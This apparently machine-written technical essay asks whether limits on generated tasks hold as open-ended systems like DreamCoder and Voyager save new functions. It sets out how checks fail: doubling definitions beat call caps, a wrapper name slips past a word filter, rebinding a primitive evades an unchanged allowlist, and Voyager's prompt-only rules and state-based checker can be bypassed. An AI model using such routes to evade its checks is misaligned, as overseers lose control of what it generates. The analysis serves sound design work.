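# Whether limits on generated tasks survive when an open-ended system extends its own vocabulary

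## How an encoding limits generated tasks, and the ways its vocabulary can grow

A task generator is a program that makes up problems for a learning system to practise on. Researchers build them because people write tasks slowly, and because a system that has mastered every task on a fixed list has nothing more to learn from it. Researchers call a system open-ended if it can keep producing new challenges, and solutions to them, for as long as it has computing power.

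Every generator writes its tasks in a format that a computer can run, called the encoding. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) define an environmental encoding as a mapping from a list of numbers to a particular environment, and point out that this mapping creates the space the generator searches. Their generator, POET, makes obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Its first version described a course with a few hand-picked parameters, such as the range of stump heights, the width of gaps and the roughness of the ground. It could produce only a finite number of obstacle types, so it would eventually run out of new courses. Wang and colleagues replaced this encoding with one in which small neural networks generate the terrain.

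A narrow encoding is a defect for a researcher who wants endless novelty, but it helps a designer keep tasks within bounds. If no parameter stands for water, no course contains water. However, many open-ended systems add to their encoding's vocabulary as they run, by saving useful procedures under new names, learning functions, or rewriting their own code. Whether the limits survive these additions depends on what the system adds.

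Encodings in current use range from a short menu to a whole programming language. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a collection of grid-world tasks, is close to a menu. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each of its tasks combines a goal from a fixed list with rules about how tiles change when the agent acts on them. One rule may produce the tile that another rule needs, so the agent sometimes has to trigger several rules in the right order. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) reports a vocabulary of six actions, 70 objects and 13 types of goal in its benchmarks. In other systems, language models write the environments as code. The pipeline in *Agent World Model* (2026) produced 1,000 such environments, backed by databases, for training agents that use software tools. In *EnvScaler* (2026), a model writes each environment as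 a Python class whose methods are the tools the agent may use. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) includes work that uses a standard operating system as the sandbox for every task.

### A small language for grid-world tasks

A toy example helps show where the limits come from. Suppose a generator writes levels for a game on a square grid. A cursor starts on the player's cell, facing north, and builds the level. The player then tries to win, and can walk north, south, east or west but not through walls. The generator's language has five operations.

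| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `step` | moves the cursor one cell forward |
| `turn` | turns the cursor a quarter-turn to the right |
| `place(x)` | puts a red block, a blue block or a wall on the cursor's cell, on top of whatever is there |
| `clear` | removes the top thing from the cursor's cell |
| `goal(x)` | sets the task: the player wins by picking up an `x` |

These five are base primitives, operations that the designers supplied at the start and did not build from others in the language. Their effects depend on the host, meaning the interpreter, simulator or operating system that carries them out. Suppose this simulator can also set a cell on fire, through an operation called `ignite`, and that it runs on an ordinary computer with files and a network connection.

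The first limit on the generator is a grammar. If the grammar defines a task as one or more building operations followed by exactly one `goal`, every level has exactly one goal. *BabyAI* (2018), a platform that gives grid-world agents instructions in a small subset of English, also uses a grammar to restrict what it generates. An instruction may contain at most one "then" or "after", and "and" may appear only inside those forms. These restrictions are meant to keep the instructions readable, but the language still contains 2.48 × 10¹⁹ of them.

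Types restrict tasks further than the grammar does by specifying which kinds of value each operation accepts. Here `place` accepts blocks and walls, while `goal` accepts only blocks. The phrase `goal(wall)` is grammatical, but a type checker rejects it, so no task requires the player to carry off a wall.

An allowlist also limits generated code by naming the only operations, modules or commands it may use. The allowlist here has five names and excludes `ignite` and any command that accesses files or the network. This matters most when the generator writes in a general language such as Python, where a call to `ignite` or to a file-deletion command is valid code.

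The reach of a language is the set of tasks or behaviours that it can express at all, however unlikely or long. The grid language has infinite reach because its programs have no maximum length, but none of its levels can contain fire. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) describes reach algebraically, as the closure of a set of primitives under some ways of combining them. It argues that a finite set of primitives yields an unbounded number of distinct combinations if at least one way of combining them is recursive or generative, types stay consistent, and the output of one step can feed another. It gives the example of the natural numbers, which can all be produced from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. That set is infinite but does not include −1. An endless supply of tasks is therefore not evidence that any particular task will eventually appear.

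### Three kinds of growth

A system can extend this language by saving a defined function, which is a new name for an expression written entirely in existing vocabulary. For example, `tower` could stand for `place(red) place(red) place(red)`. DreamCoder, a program that learns functions from problems it has solved, and Voyager, an agent that saves skills while playing Minecraft, both extend their vocabularies mainly this way.

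An added primitive is a new operation whose effects the earlier vocabulary could not produce. If someone adds `ignite` to the allowlist, levels can burn, which no arrangement of the original five operations could make happen.

A change to the host alters what the existing words do without changing the vocabulary. For example, if an edit to the simulator makes red blocks burst into flame when the player comes near, every stored level with a red block now includes fire, even though the level's code is unchanged.

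Programming-language research has had names for much the same division since at least the 1970s. Zingaro (2007), in *Modern Extensible Languages*, takes them from Standish. Paraphrase adds a feature by using features already present, as a macro does when it expands into ordinary code. Orthophrase adds what the available primitives cannot express, such as input and output in a language that has neither. Metaphrase changes the interpretation of elements already in the language. The match with host changes is loose because Standish was thinking of how a compiler reads expressions, not of simulators.

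A designer's term for an addition does not reliably show what kind of addition it is. Momennejad and Raileanu propose finding patterns of operations that recur in successful solutions, packaging each one, and returning it to the inventory as a "higher-order primitive". They compare this to turning a recurring block of code into a reusable function, and the result is a defined function, despite its name. Another of their examples is harder to classify. An agent that enters an underwater world keeps its old plan but binds the step `move_to` to `swim_to`. If the agent could already swim, it has only combined old parts in a new way. If `swim_to` arrives with the underwater world, it is an added primitive, even though the plan is familiar.

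### Why defined functions leave reach unchanged

Take two definitions, the second of which uses the first:

```
post(x) = place(x) place(x)
gate(x) = post(x) step step post(x)
```

Unfolding means replacing every defined function with its body until only base primitives remain. `gate(wall)` unfolds first to `post(wall) step step post(wall)`, and then to `place(wall) place(wall) step step place(wall) place(wall)`, which builds the same level.

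This works for any number of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, numbered in the order the system defined them, as long as each body uses only base primitives and lower-numbered functions.

1. The function f₁ has no earlier function to call, so its body already consists of base primitives.
2. Now take any later function fₖ, and suppose that all the functions before it have finite versions in base primitives. The body of fₖ contains a finite number of calls to them. Replace each call with the base version, putting the call's arguments where the parameters stood. The result is finite and contains nothing but base primitives, so fₖ has a base version as well.
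3. By induction, every function has one. A program contains a finite number of calls, and replacing them all gives a base program that does the same thing, because each replacement only exchanges a name for what it stands for.

If the original language could not express a burning level, the enlarged one cannot either, however many functions the system has saved. The same reasoning supports a method of data compression that stores a long string as a set of rules that generate only that string. *Traversing Grammar-Compressed Trees with Constant Delay* (2015) requires that no symbol lead back to itself through the rules, so repeated replacement turns each symbol into exactly one string.

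Logicians reached a similar result for definitions in mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two criteria that a definition should meet when added to an existing language, called the ground language. The first, conservativeness, requires that any sentence of the ground language provable with the definition was already provable without it. For example, nobody should be able to establish new facts about the moon by stipulating what a word means. An extension that meets this criterion is called a conservative extension. The second, eliminability, requires that every sentence containing the new word be equivalent to some sentence without it.

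Felleisen (1991), in *On the expressive power of programming languages*, applied both criteria, conservativeness and eliminability, to programs. An extension is conservative if every old program behaves in the larger language as it did in the smaller one. A defined function meets both criteria. `ignite` is also conservative, since any level that does not use it comes out as before, but it is not eliminable, because no combination of old operations makes fire. The edit that makes red blocks burn is not conservative, because it changes what old programs do. A designer who knows only that an extension is conservative can therefore conclude that the old tasks still work, but cannot conclude anything about the new ones.

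Some additions to a vocabulary look like definitions but aren't. According to Hume's Principle, the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired one to one. Some philosophers of mathematics offer this as an implicit definition of "the number of", but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it violates both criteria for a definition. One can use it to prove, for any n, that at least n objects exist.

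### Expressive power is not the same as reach

Felleisen wanted to make sense of the common claim that one programming language is more expressive than another. Almost all the languages in question are universal, meaning they can compute the same functions, so he compared them by what it takes to translate a new construct away. A construct is eliminable if a mechanical translation removes it, leaves all the other constructs in place, and yields a legal program that halts exactly when the original does. It is macro-expressible if, in addition, one fixed template can replace every use of it. For example, `repeat s until e` can be replaced with `s; while not e do s`.

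He then proved that if two fragments of code behave alike in every program of the old language but differently in some program of the larger one, no template in the old language can replace the new construct. In the grid language, `place(red) clear` has the same effect as writing nothing. If we add an operation `tally`, which puts down one wall for each time `place` has run so far, then `place(red) clear tally` leaves a wall but `tally` on its own leaves none, so `tally` has no template.

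Yet every finished level that `tally` can build was available before, because anyone who has the whole program can count the calls to `place` and write out the walls one by one. The language is more expressive by Felleisen's measure, since this translation needs information from the entire program, but its reach over finished levels has not grown. Adding `ignite` does extend that reach, but Felleisen's test does not detect this, because fire does nothing to distinguish `place(red) clear` from an empty program. Felleisen notes that the converse of his theorem fails, and gives the example of pairing functions in a simply typed language, which add power without breaking any old equivalence.

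Python can already express any computable function, so saving new skills does not expand what a generator that writes Python can compute. Restrictions can still limit how its programs affect the outside world. For example, Python code without network access can compose a message, encrypt it and work out the address, but it cannot send the message.

### The conditions of the proof

The proof assumed that no function calls itself, directly or through others. Suppose a system saves `march = step march`. Unfolding gives `step step march`, then `step step step march`, and `march` always remains at the end. The grid language has no loops, so each of its original programs runs through its finite text once and stops. Running `march` never stops, which was not possible in the language before.

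Recursion also makes more useful programs possible. Suppose the language has a test for the edge of the grid, and `march` means "if the cursor is not at the edge, take a step and march". This short program reaches the edge of a grid of any size, whereas a loop-free program with n steps can move at most n cells. Recursion also extends languages that already have bounded loops. If a language's only loops run a number of times fixed when the loop begins, its programs always halt, and they compute only the primitive recursive functions. Unrestricted recursion adds others, such as the Ackermann function, which grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

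A recursive definition adds nothing if the base can already express what it defines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of exponentiation in arithmetic, defined by m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m. The second equation uses exponentiation to define exponentiation, but a theorem of Peano arithmetic supplies an equivalent definition that isn't circular. The same definition may therefore meet the two criteria in one ground language and fail them in another. Even when recursion does add something, it doesn't add new basic actions. However long `march` runs, each thing it does is still a `step`. Recursion may therefore break a rule that every level must be finished at some point, but it doesn't break a rule against fire.

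For unfolding to preserve meaning, a name in a body must also refer to the same thing after the replacement as before. Zingaro shows how easily this goes wrong in C, where macros simply substitute text. A macro that swaps two variables may use a temporary variable called `t`. If the programmer uses it to swap a variable also called `t`, the macro's `t` hides the programmer's and the swap does nothing. He reports an analysis by Ernst and colleagues of 26 C programs, totaling 1.4 million lines of code, in which 23% of macro definitions had latent errors of this general sort.

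A system that saves skills can run into the same problem by overwriting them. If it stores a new version of `post`, the behavior of `gate` changes too, without `gate` being edited, and any earlier approval of `gate` was for a different function. The reach stays the same as long as the new `post` uses only the old vocabulary. It is worse if new code binds the name `place` to `ignite`, because levels can then burn even though the allowlist still shows the same five names.

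The unfolded text must also be a legal program, which is the first requirement in Felleisen's definition. Suppose `finish` stands for `goal(red)` and the grammar treats every saved name as a building operation. Then `finish finish goal(blue)` passes the grammar check but unfolds into a level with three goals, which the original grammar forbids. Type checking has the same gap if the checker accepts `prize(x) = goal(x)` without recording that `x` must be a block, because it then also accepts `prize(wall)`. To close these gaps, the checker can either give each new name the grammatical category and types that its body requires, or check the program again after unfolding.

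### The doubling example

The proof also took for granted that a base program may be as long as it likes. Designers often cap the length of generated code, and definitions defeat that cap very quickly. Let `w0` place one block, and let every later function call the one before it twice:

```
w0  = place(red)
w1  = w0 w0
w2  = w1 w1
...
w20 = w19 w19
```

Each function places twice as many blocks as its predecessor, so `wk` places 2ᵏ blocks and a single call to `w20` places 1,048,576. The whole library contains 41 written calls. If the designer allows ten calls per program, a program with one call to `w20` passes. A limit of ten calls per function body does not help either, since no body has more than two. Ten more definitions of the same form bring the total above a billion. *Compression by Contracting Straight-Line Programs* (2021) uses the same doubling grammar to show that a few rules can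 stand for an exponentially longer string. The "billion laughs" attack exploits the same kind of growth with an XML file that defines ten entities, nine of them as ten copies of the one before. A program that tries to read the file ends up with a billion copies of the word "lol".

In the original grid language, every written call ran exactly one operation, so a cap of ten written calls also limited levels to ten blocks. The first definition let one written call run many operations, so the cap on calls no longer limited levels to ten blocks. The enlarged language can therefore generate the level with a million blocks, which the original capped language could not. Adding a definition extended the language's reach in this case because the size cap had been the limit.

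A cap on unfolded work still holds when the vocabulary grows. The checker can apply it without writing out a million operations, by storing a count with each name and adding up the counts in each new body, which takes 20 additions for `w20`. Alternatively, the host can count every `place` as it happens and stop at, say, 1,000. Counting at run time also works with loops and recursion, where it is often impossible to tell beforehand how long a program will run. Neither method limits the total across tasks, so a generator that stays within 1,000 blocks per level can still place a million blocks over a thousand levels.

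A check that looks only at names fails for the same reason as a cap on written calls. Suppose levels for beginners must not remove anything, so a filter rejects any program containing the word `clear`. If the system then saves `tidy = step clear`, a level that calls `tidy` passes the filter. It would also pass an allowlist if the system automatically added each saved function to the list. The same filter finds `clear` when applied to the unfolded text.

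### Reach, quantity and content

"No level contains fire" is a limit on reach. Whether it survives in a given system depends on whether every new name expands into the old primitives and whether the host still gives those primitives their old effects. For a limit on quantity, such as "No level has more than 1,000 blocks", it depends on whether the cap counts written calls or the work the host carries out.

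"No level is impossible to win" belongs to neither group. It is a content rule, a limit on what a task or skill is for or leads to, as opposed to which operations it uses. The question to put to a content rule is who or what judges the outcome, since the vocabulary does not settle it. The following function uses only permitted operations:

```
cell = step place(wall)
       turn step turn step place(wall)
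       step turn step place(wall)
       step turn step place(wall)
```

It puts a wall on each of the four cells next to the player. If `step place(red) goal(red)` follows, the red block is outside the walls, where the player can never reach it. The encoding could already produce this level before `cell` was defined, so the definition doesn't weaken the encoding's protection, which never covered this case.

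The definition does change how often such a level turns up. In a crude model, if the generator picks each building operation at random from the six available (`step`, `turn`, `clear`, and `place` with a red block, a blue block or a wall), it has about one chance in 470 billion of writing those 15 operations in a row. After the system has saved `cell`, the generator has seven words to pick from, and each pick has a one in seven chance of walling the player in.

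## DreamCoder: functions built from a fixed set of typed primitives

DreamCoder is a program that solves small programming tasks and saves the code its solutions share as new functions. It adds only defined functions to its vocabulary. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) tests it on eight kinds of problem, including editing text, drawing pictures and recovering physical laws from numbers. Language models now write much harder programs, but DreamCoder is still useful here because it has an explicit formula for how likely it is to produce any given program, so one can calculate the effect of adding a function.

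### One cycle of learning

A task usually consists of a few example inputs with the correct outputs. For instance, if the examples pair `[1 2 3]` with `[4 3 2]`, a correct program adds one to each number and reverses the list. The library, written L, is the set of functions the system can use to build programs, and at first it contains only base primitives. Each cycle has a wake phase, an abstraction phase and a dreaming phase.

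In the wake phase, the system looks for a program to solve each task x in the training set X:

```
ρₓ = argmax over ρ of  P[x|ρ] · P[ρ|L]
```

Here ρ is a candidate program, and "argmax" picks ρₓ, the candidate that makes the product largest for task x. P[x|ρ] is the probability that ρ produces the examples in x. For tasks with fixed inputs and outputs, it is 1 if ρ gets every example right and 0 otherwise. P[ρ|L] is the prior, the probability of writing ρ by drawing functions at random from L. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives this prior as a product with one factor for each function in the program. Every factor is below 1, so longer programs tend to be less probable, and ρₓ is usually a short correct program. The system tries candidates in an order suggested by a neural network and keeps the best five for each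 task.

The abstraction phase then chooses a new library:

```
L = argmax over L of  P[L] · ∏ over x in X of
        ( max over refactorings ρ of ρₓ of  P[x|ρ] · P[ρ|L] )
```

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the bracketed term across all the tasks. A refactoring of ρₓ is a differently written program that does the same thing, and "max" selects the version that is most probable under the proposed library. P[L] is a prior over libraries that falls exponentially with the total size of their functions. A new function therefore has to shorten the solutions by more than it lengthens the library. For example, adding a ten-call fragment to the library as a function, when it occurs in four solutions, shortens those solutions by 36 calls in total and lengthens the library by about ten.

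Refactoring matters because solutions often share structure that isn't visible in their code. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number. Written in very basic primitives, both programs mix the arithmetic with the instructions for walking through the list. Once the system separates the two, the shared part is `map`, a standard function that applies another function to each item. Listing the roughly 10¹⁴ refactorings in this example would take centuries, but DreamCoder can compute a compressed representation of them in minutes.

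The dreaming phase trains the neural network that guides the search:

```
train Q(ρ|x) ≈ P[ρ|x,L],  with x drawn from X (replay) or from L (fantasy)
```

P[ρ|x,L] is the probability that ρ is the right program given the task and the library. Q(ρ|x) is the network's estimate of that probability from the examples in x. Half of the network's training tasks are replays of tasks from X. The other half are "fantasies", which the system makes by sampling a random program from the library, running it on inputs from the training tasks, and taking the results as the outputs of a new task. It then solves this task by the same search as the wake phase and trains the network on the solution it finds. Ellis and colleagues needed these extra tasks because they typically supplied only 100 to 200 of their own, too few to train a large network.

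DreamCoder's fantasies make it a task generator that, according to Ellis and colleagues, produces "an endless stream of random problems". It encodes tasks using its library, so its task vocabulary grows with every cycle. In the drawing experiments, most fantasies were simple line segments at the start. After 20 cycles, they combined learned shapes in arrangements absent from the training tasks.

The generator does not choose tasks for their interest or usefulness. Ellis and colleagues suggested, as a next step for research, agents that generate their own problems out of curiosity or as stepping stones to harder ones. The abstraction phase does not compress solutions to fantasies. Fantasies affect the library indirectly, by training a network that then solves more of the tasks in X.

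### A sorting program of five calls

For the list-processing experiment, Ellis and colleagues used 218 problems, each with 15 examples, and trained DreamCoder on 109 of the problems. DreamCoder started with general list operations and added about 20 functions. It first learned `filter`, which keeps the items in a list that pass a test. It used `filter` to define a function that finds the largest number in a list, used that function to define one that finds the nth largest, and used the nth-largest function to sort lists.

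The sorting program makes five calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes of search. Expanded into the initial primitives, it makes 32 calls. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find that version.

Even so, the starting language could already express sorting. Ellis and colleagues say that equivalent programs "could in principle be written in the starting language", as the unfolding proof implies. DreamCoder meets the proof's condition on circular definitions because each learned function calls only primitives and functions learned earlier. Its programs can repeat steps only by using base primitives. In most experiments, the only primitives that allowed this were operations such as `map` and `fold`, which work through a list item by item. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues instead supplied a primitive for general recursion,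 the Y combinator, along with a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. DreamCoder rebuilt `map`, `fold` and other standard functions from these, using about a year of total processor time. This also added nothing to what the language could express, because the starting language could already express any recursive function.

The rules about types stay fixed too. DreamCoder writes its programs in a polymorphically typed lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs only define functions and apply them to arguments. "Polymorphic" means that one function can work the same way on many types of data. For instance, `map` takes a list of any type and a function that accepts items of that type. Each learned function gets the type that its body requires, so a call like `prize(wall)` in the grid language would fail the type check. Types do not restrict what a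 function is for, since a function that sorts a list of numbers and one that deletes everything in it can have the same type.

Learning does change how many problems DreamCoder can solve in a given time. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved 3.7% within ten minutes each before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

### How far the odds can move

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the starting language has 10 primitives and the generator picks each call uniformly at random. The chance that it writes one particular 32-call program is

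```
(1/10)³² = 10⁻³²
```

Now suppose the system has learned 20 functions, so that it has 30 to choose from, and that the same program takes five calls:

```
(1/30)⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸
```

The program is now about 4 × 10²⁴ times as likely. A generator writing a million programs a second would take, on average, about 3 × 10¹⁸ years to produce it in the old language and 24 seconds in the new one. The system makes each fantasy by sampling a program, so the same odds apply to the fantasies. A task that would never have turned up in practice now appears about four times in every 100 million samples.

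The calculation leaves out the variables and constants that DreamCoder must also choose, and other programs that would do the same job. It also treats all choices as equally likely, whereas DreamCoder gives each function a weight and adjusts the weights to fit the solutions it has found. Including these details would change the numbers but not the mechanism. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the size of the program. A larger library increases the breadth but can greatly reduce the depth.

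Adding functions shifts probability towards programs that contain the saved fragments and away from the rest. In the simplified model, the probability of a five-call program that uses only base primitives falls from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁸, because each call is now chosen from a set with 20 more alternatives.

A designer might leave a dangerous task expressible in the language because the generator would need longer than the age of the universe to find it. Once the system has saved the right fragments, that protection is gone, even though the primitives are the same and every program still passes the type checker. A better search method can also remove the protection, without adding any functions. The figure of 10⁷² years is for brute-force search, and a language model does not write a sorting program by trying every combination of primitives.

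The solved tasks determine which fragments the system saves. In an example from Wong and colleagues, which starts with a program that draws a large hexagon, compressing a set of similar drawings may yield a function for polygons whose sides are always 3 units long, although a programmer would probably let the length vary. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of compression with what people do. In the study, 60 people rebuilt a series of geometric patterns from simple parts and could save any construction for later. In one of the two experiments, each group of four patterns shared a hidden component, so it helped to anticipate later patterns. People's choices of what to save were consistent with preparing for future patterns. Neither algorithms that compress past solutions nor models based on GPT-5.2 reproduced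 these choices. One advantage of compressing past work is that the solved tasks give a designer some warning of what the generator will soon produce more often.

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a task generator whose designers can control how likely each task is separately from which tasks are possible. Each task shows a grid before and after a hidden sequence of operations, which the learner must work out. The simplest mode has eight primitives, giving 8⁶, or 262,144, possible six-step sequences. The generator also reuses sequences from stored pools. Half the time it takes a whole sequence of the required length from a pool, and otherwise it chains shorter entries together. If it chose evenly from a pool of 100 six-step sequences, each would appear on average at least once in every 200 six-step tasks, instead of once in every 262,144. The set of possible sequences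 would stay the same. Another mode adds three primitives as the levels get harder, which raises the number of possible six-step sequences to 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. All seven learning systems that Baek and colleagues tested stalled within the first two of the eight levels.

### Library learners after DreamCoder

DreamCoder's method of listing refactorings becomes very expensive as programs get longer. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, replaced it with a tool called Stitch, which looks for repeated patterns in the text of the programs as they stand. Two of the expressions in their example are:

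```
+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)
+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))
```

Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in piece by piece. It might reach `(+ 3 ??)`, where `??` is unfinished, and then `(+ 3 (* α β))`, which becomes a new function, `fn0`, with arguments α and β. This shortens `(+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2))` to `(fn0 (+ 2 4) 2)` and `(+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))` to `(fn0 4 (+ 3 x))`. Stitch looks for patterns whose size multiplied by their number of uses is high. Filling in a gap can never make a pattern fit in more places, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could save. It drops a pattern once that maximum falls below the saving from the best function found so far. Bowers and colleagues found Stitch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, with about a hundredth of the memory use and libraries of similar quality. Putting the arguments back into the body of `fn0` recovers the original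 code, so Stitch does not expand the set of programs that can be expressed either.

Stitch can miss two fragments that mean the same thing but look different, such as `x + 1` and `1 + x`. Babble handles these with a list of equations that specify which expressions are equivalent. It stores the equivalent versions together in a structure called an e-graph, then looks for the largest pattern they share, replacing the parts that differ with variables. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) adapts this method to music. According to *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026), Stitch guarantees that its functions are optimal but cannot use such equations. If an equation is false, the rewritten program may behave differently from the original, even though its functions still contain only old vocabulary. *Twitch* (2026) uses Stitch to shorten the terms in mathematical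 proofs about equations.

These methods depend on the regularity of the lambda calculus, where almost any fragment can become a function or an argument. *Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) applied Stitch to a subset of Python and found that many of its suggestions were not legal Python. Some would require calls such as `f(x, ==, y)`, but Python does not allow a comparison operator as an argument. Others changed a variable inside the new function without returning the new value to the code that needed it. From 122 short programs, Leroy rejected 3,123 suggestions that were incomplete pieces of code, 32 with illegal arguments and about 42,000 that were too small to be useful. The six remaining functions were used an average of 2.5 times each. They made the programs slightly shorter, but the total code, including the library, grew by 1.2%.

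A language model can avoid illegal syntax by writing the library itself, but nothing guarantees that the new code is equivalent to the old. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model propose several ways to rewrite groups of Python programs around shared functions. Their system, Librarian, discards any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original and keeps the most compressed of the rest. On competition problems, the share of tests passed rose by 6.3 percentage points, so some of the rewritten programs behaved differently from the originals. The model may also use Python operations that none of the original programs contained. Its functions are still defined in terms of Python as a whole, but not necessarily in terms of the smaller vocabulary that the old programs used.

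### Whether language models reuse what they save

In DreamCoder, saving a function to the library immediately changes which programs are likely to be generated, because the sampler can draw that function. A language model has to retrieve a saved function and then call it, and early systems rarely did. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems whose developers had credited their results to learned libraries. LEGO-Prover, which writes formal mathematical proofs, had saved over 20,000 lemmas, or small intermediate results. Only one appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. TroVE, which solves mathematics problems with Python, ended up with 15 learned functions and successfully reused them three times in 3,201 questions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues prevented TroVE from reusing functions but gave it the same number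 of attempts, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested.

The same team repeated the LEGO-Prover study with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini produced 273 successful proofs between them. The models sometimes copied a saved lemma word for word into a proof, but never copied the same lemma into proofs of different problems. LEGO-Prover cost about 6 to 14 times as much per attempt as a simpler method, and its advantage disappeared when both had the same budget. These results may partly reflect the choice of problems. In the earlier study, the team suspected that the mathematics questions given to TroVE were too varied to share much beyond what Python's standard libraries already cover.

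Reuse is more common when tasks share parts. Librarian's libraries for competition problems each contained about ten functions, which were called five times on average, although 38% were used only once. In *SkillCraft* (2026), a benchmark designed around repeated combinations of tools, agents called saved skills 2.3 to 3.0 times on average in easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times in hard ones. *SkillAny* (2026) reports that a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4.1 used a saved skill in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the website.

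Frequent use does not prove that a library helps. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves whole specialised agents, each with its own instructions and tools, and calls them again on later tasks. In a series of 50 tasks, 79% to 86% of the agents it called came from the library, depending on which model controlled the system. In a separate test on 50 software problems, the full system solved 30 and a version with no library solved 24. The full system still solved 28 when Wu and colleagues shuffled the saved content so that it received the wrong material. With so few problems, these differences could be due to chance.

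Stronger evidence comes from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote control programs for simulated robot arms and saved useful code for later tasks. On 105 difficult tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with the library it had written itself, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. The model was the same in each case, so the content of the library made the difference. About half of Opus's programs for these tasks also imported skills it had written in a different simulator, mostly routines for gripping and moving.

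This reuse was uneven. The final programs in SEAR imported only 16% to 21% of the available skill modules, and the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, never reused 51% to 71% of the skills it saved. A few popular functions can therefore account for most of the change in the odds, so the number of functions in a library is a poor measure of that change. Overwriting, which can undo an earlier approval, was also common. Newer versions had replaced 96 to 133 skills in each library.

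## Voyager: a growing skill library over a fixed game interface

Voyager plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs and saving the ones that work. Players dig up the blocks that make up the game's landscape and turn the materials into tools. Better tools let them collect rarer materials, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 choose the tasks, write the programs and judge the results, without training it further.

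Like DreamCoder, Voyager builds new functions out of old ones, starting from operations that its designers supplied. DreamCoder's type checker rejects programs that break its type rules, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote many of Voyager's rules as English instructions to GPT-4.

### From task to saved skill

Shortened, the published pseudocode looks like this:

```
repeat without end:
    task = propose(state, completed tasks, failed tasks)
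    repeat at most 4 times:
        skills = retrieve(task, feedback)
        code = write(task, skills, last code, feedback, errors, critique)
        state, feedback, errors = run(code)
        success, critique = check(task, state)
        leave this inner loop if success
    if success:  save(code), list the task as completed
    otherwise:   list the task as failed
```

In the `propose` step, GPT-4 receives a description of the player's belongings, health and surroundings, and the lists of completed and failed tasks. It names one new task that should be interesting but not too hard yet. The first task might be to obtain a wood log.

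In the `write` step, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for Mineflayer, a programming interface that controls a Minecraft character. Its prompt lists base primitives, including some that Wang and colleagues wrote, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`, and others that come directly from Mineflayer, such as `bot.fish()` and `bot.sleep()`. The prompt also includes the five saved skills whose descriptions best match the task. The relevant skill was among the top five in 96.5% of 309 test retrievals.

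After a failed attempt, GPT-4 revises its program using any error messages and a log of what happened. The log might include a note that the player needs two more planks to make a stick.

The success checker is a second GPT-4 model. It receives the task and the player's state after the run, but not the program. In the worked examples in its prompt, five pieces of raw iron in the inventory count as proof of having mined five blocks of iron ore, and a full hunger bar counts as proof of having eaten. A player who took the iron from a chest, or who wasn't hungry to begin with, would pass too. Voyager saves a program on this verdict alone, so it can save one that breaks the rules for writing programs, as long as the player ends up in the right state.

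### Requests and enforced limits

| Limit | Where it is set | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks take short forms such as "Mine [quantity] [block]" | Task prompt | GPT-4's compliance |
| No placing, building, planting or trading tasks | Task prompt | GPT-4's compliance |
| Programs use `mineBlock` and similar functions instead of raw Mineflayer calls | Code prompt | GPT-4's compliance |
| No infinite loops, recursive functions or event listeners | Code prompt | GPT-4's compliance |
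| Programs search for blocks only within a distance of 32 | Code prompt | GPT-4's compliance |
| At most four attempts at a task | Main loop | Voyager's own software |
| Only successful programs enter the library | Main loop | Voyager's software, acting on GPT-4's verdict |
| Programs call only functions that exist | JavaScript | The interpreter |
| Players make only items that exist in the game | Minecraft | The game server |

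The first five limits are instructions in the prompts, and GPT-4 did not always follow them. It sometimes called functions that were not on the supplied list, and it proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. These mistakes only wasted attempts, because the interpreter and the game could not carry them out. The code prompt also tells GPT-4 to use `mineBlock` instead of `bot.dig`, but `bot.dig` is a real Mineflayer function, so a program that calls it still runs.

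The ban on event listeners is also only a request. An event listener is code that runs when something happens, possibly long after the program that created it has finished. If GPT-4 used one anyway, the program could pass the check and act later.

The short task forms aren't a grammar either. The prompt's list of examples ends with "etc.", and the checker's prompt includes a task that fits none of them, depositing useless items in a chest. A parser would reject a task with the wrong form in the grid language, but a Voyager task is a line of English, and GPT-4 determines how to act on it.

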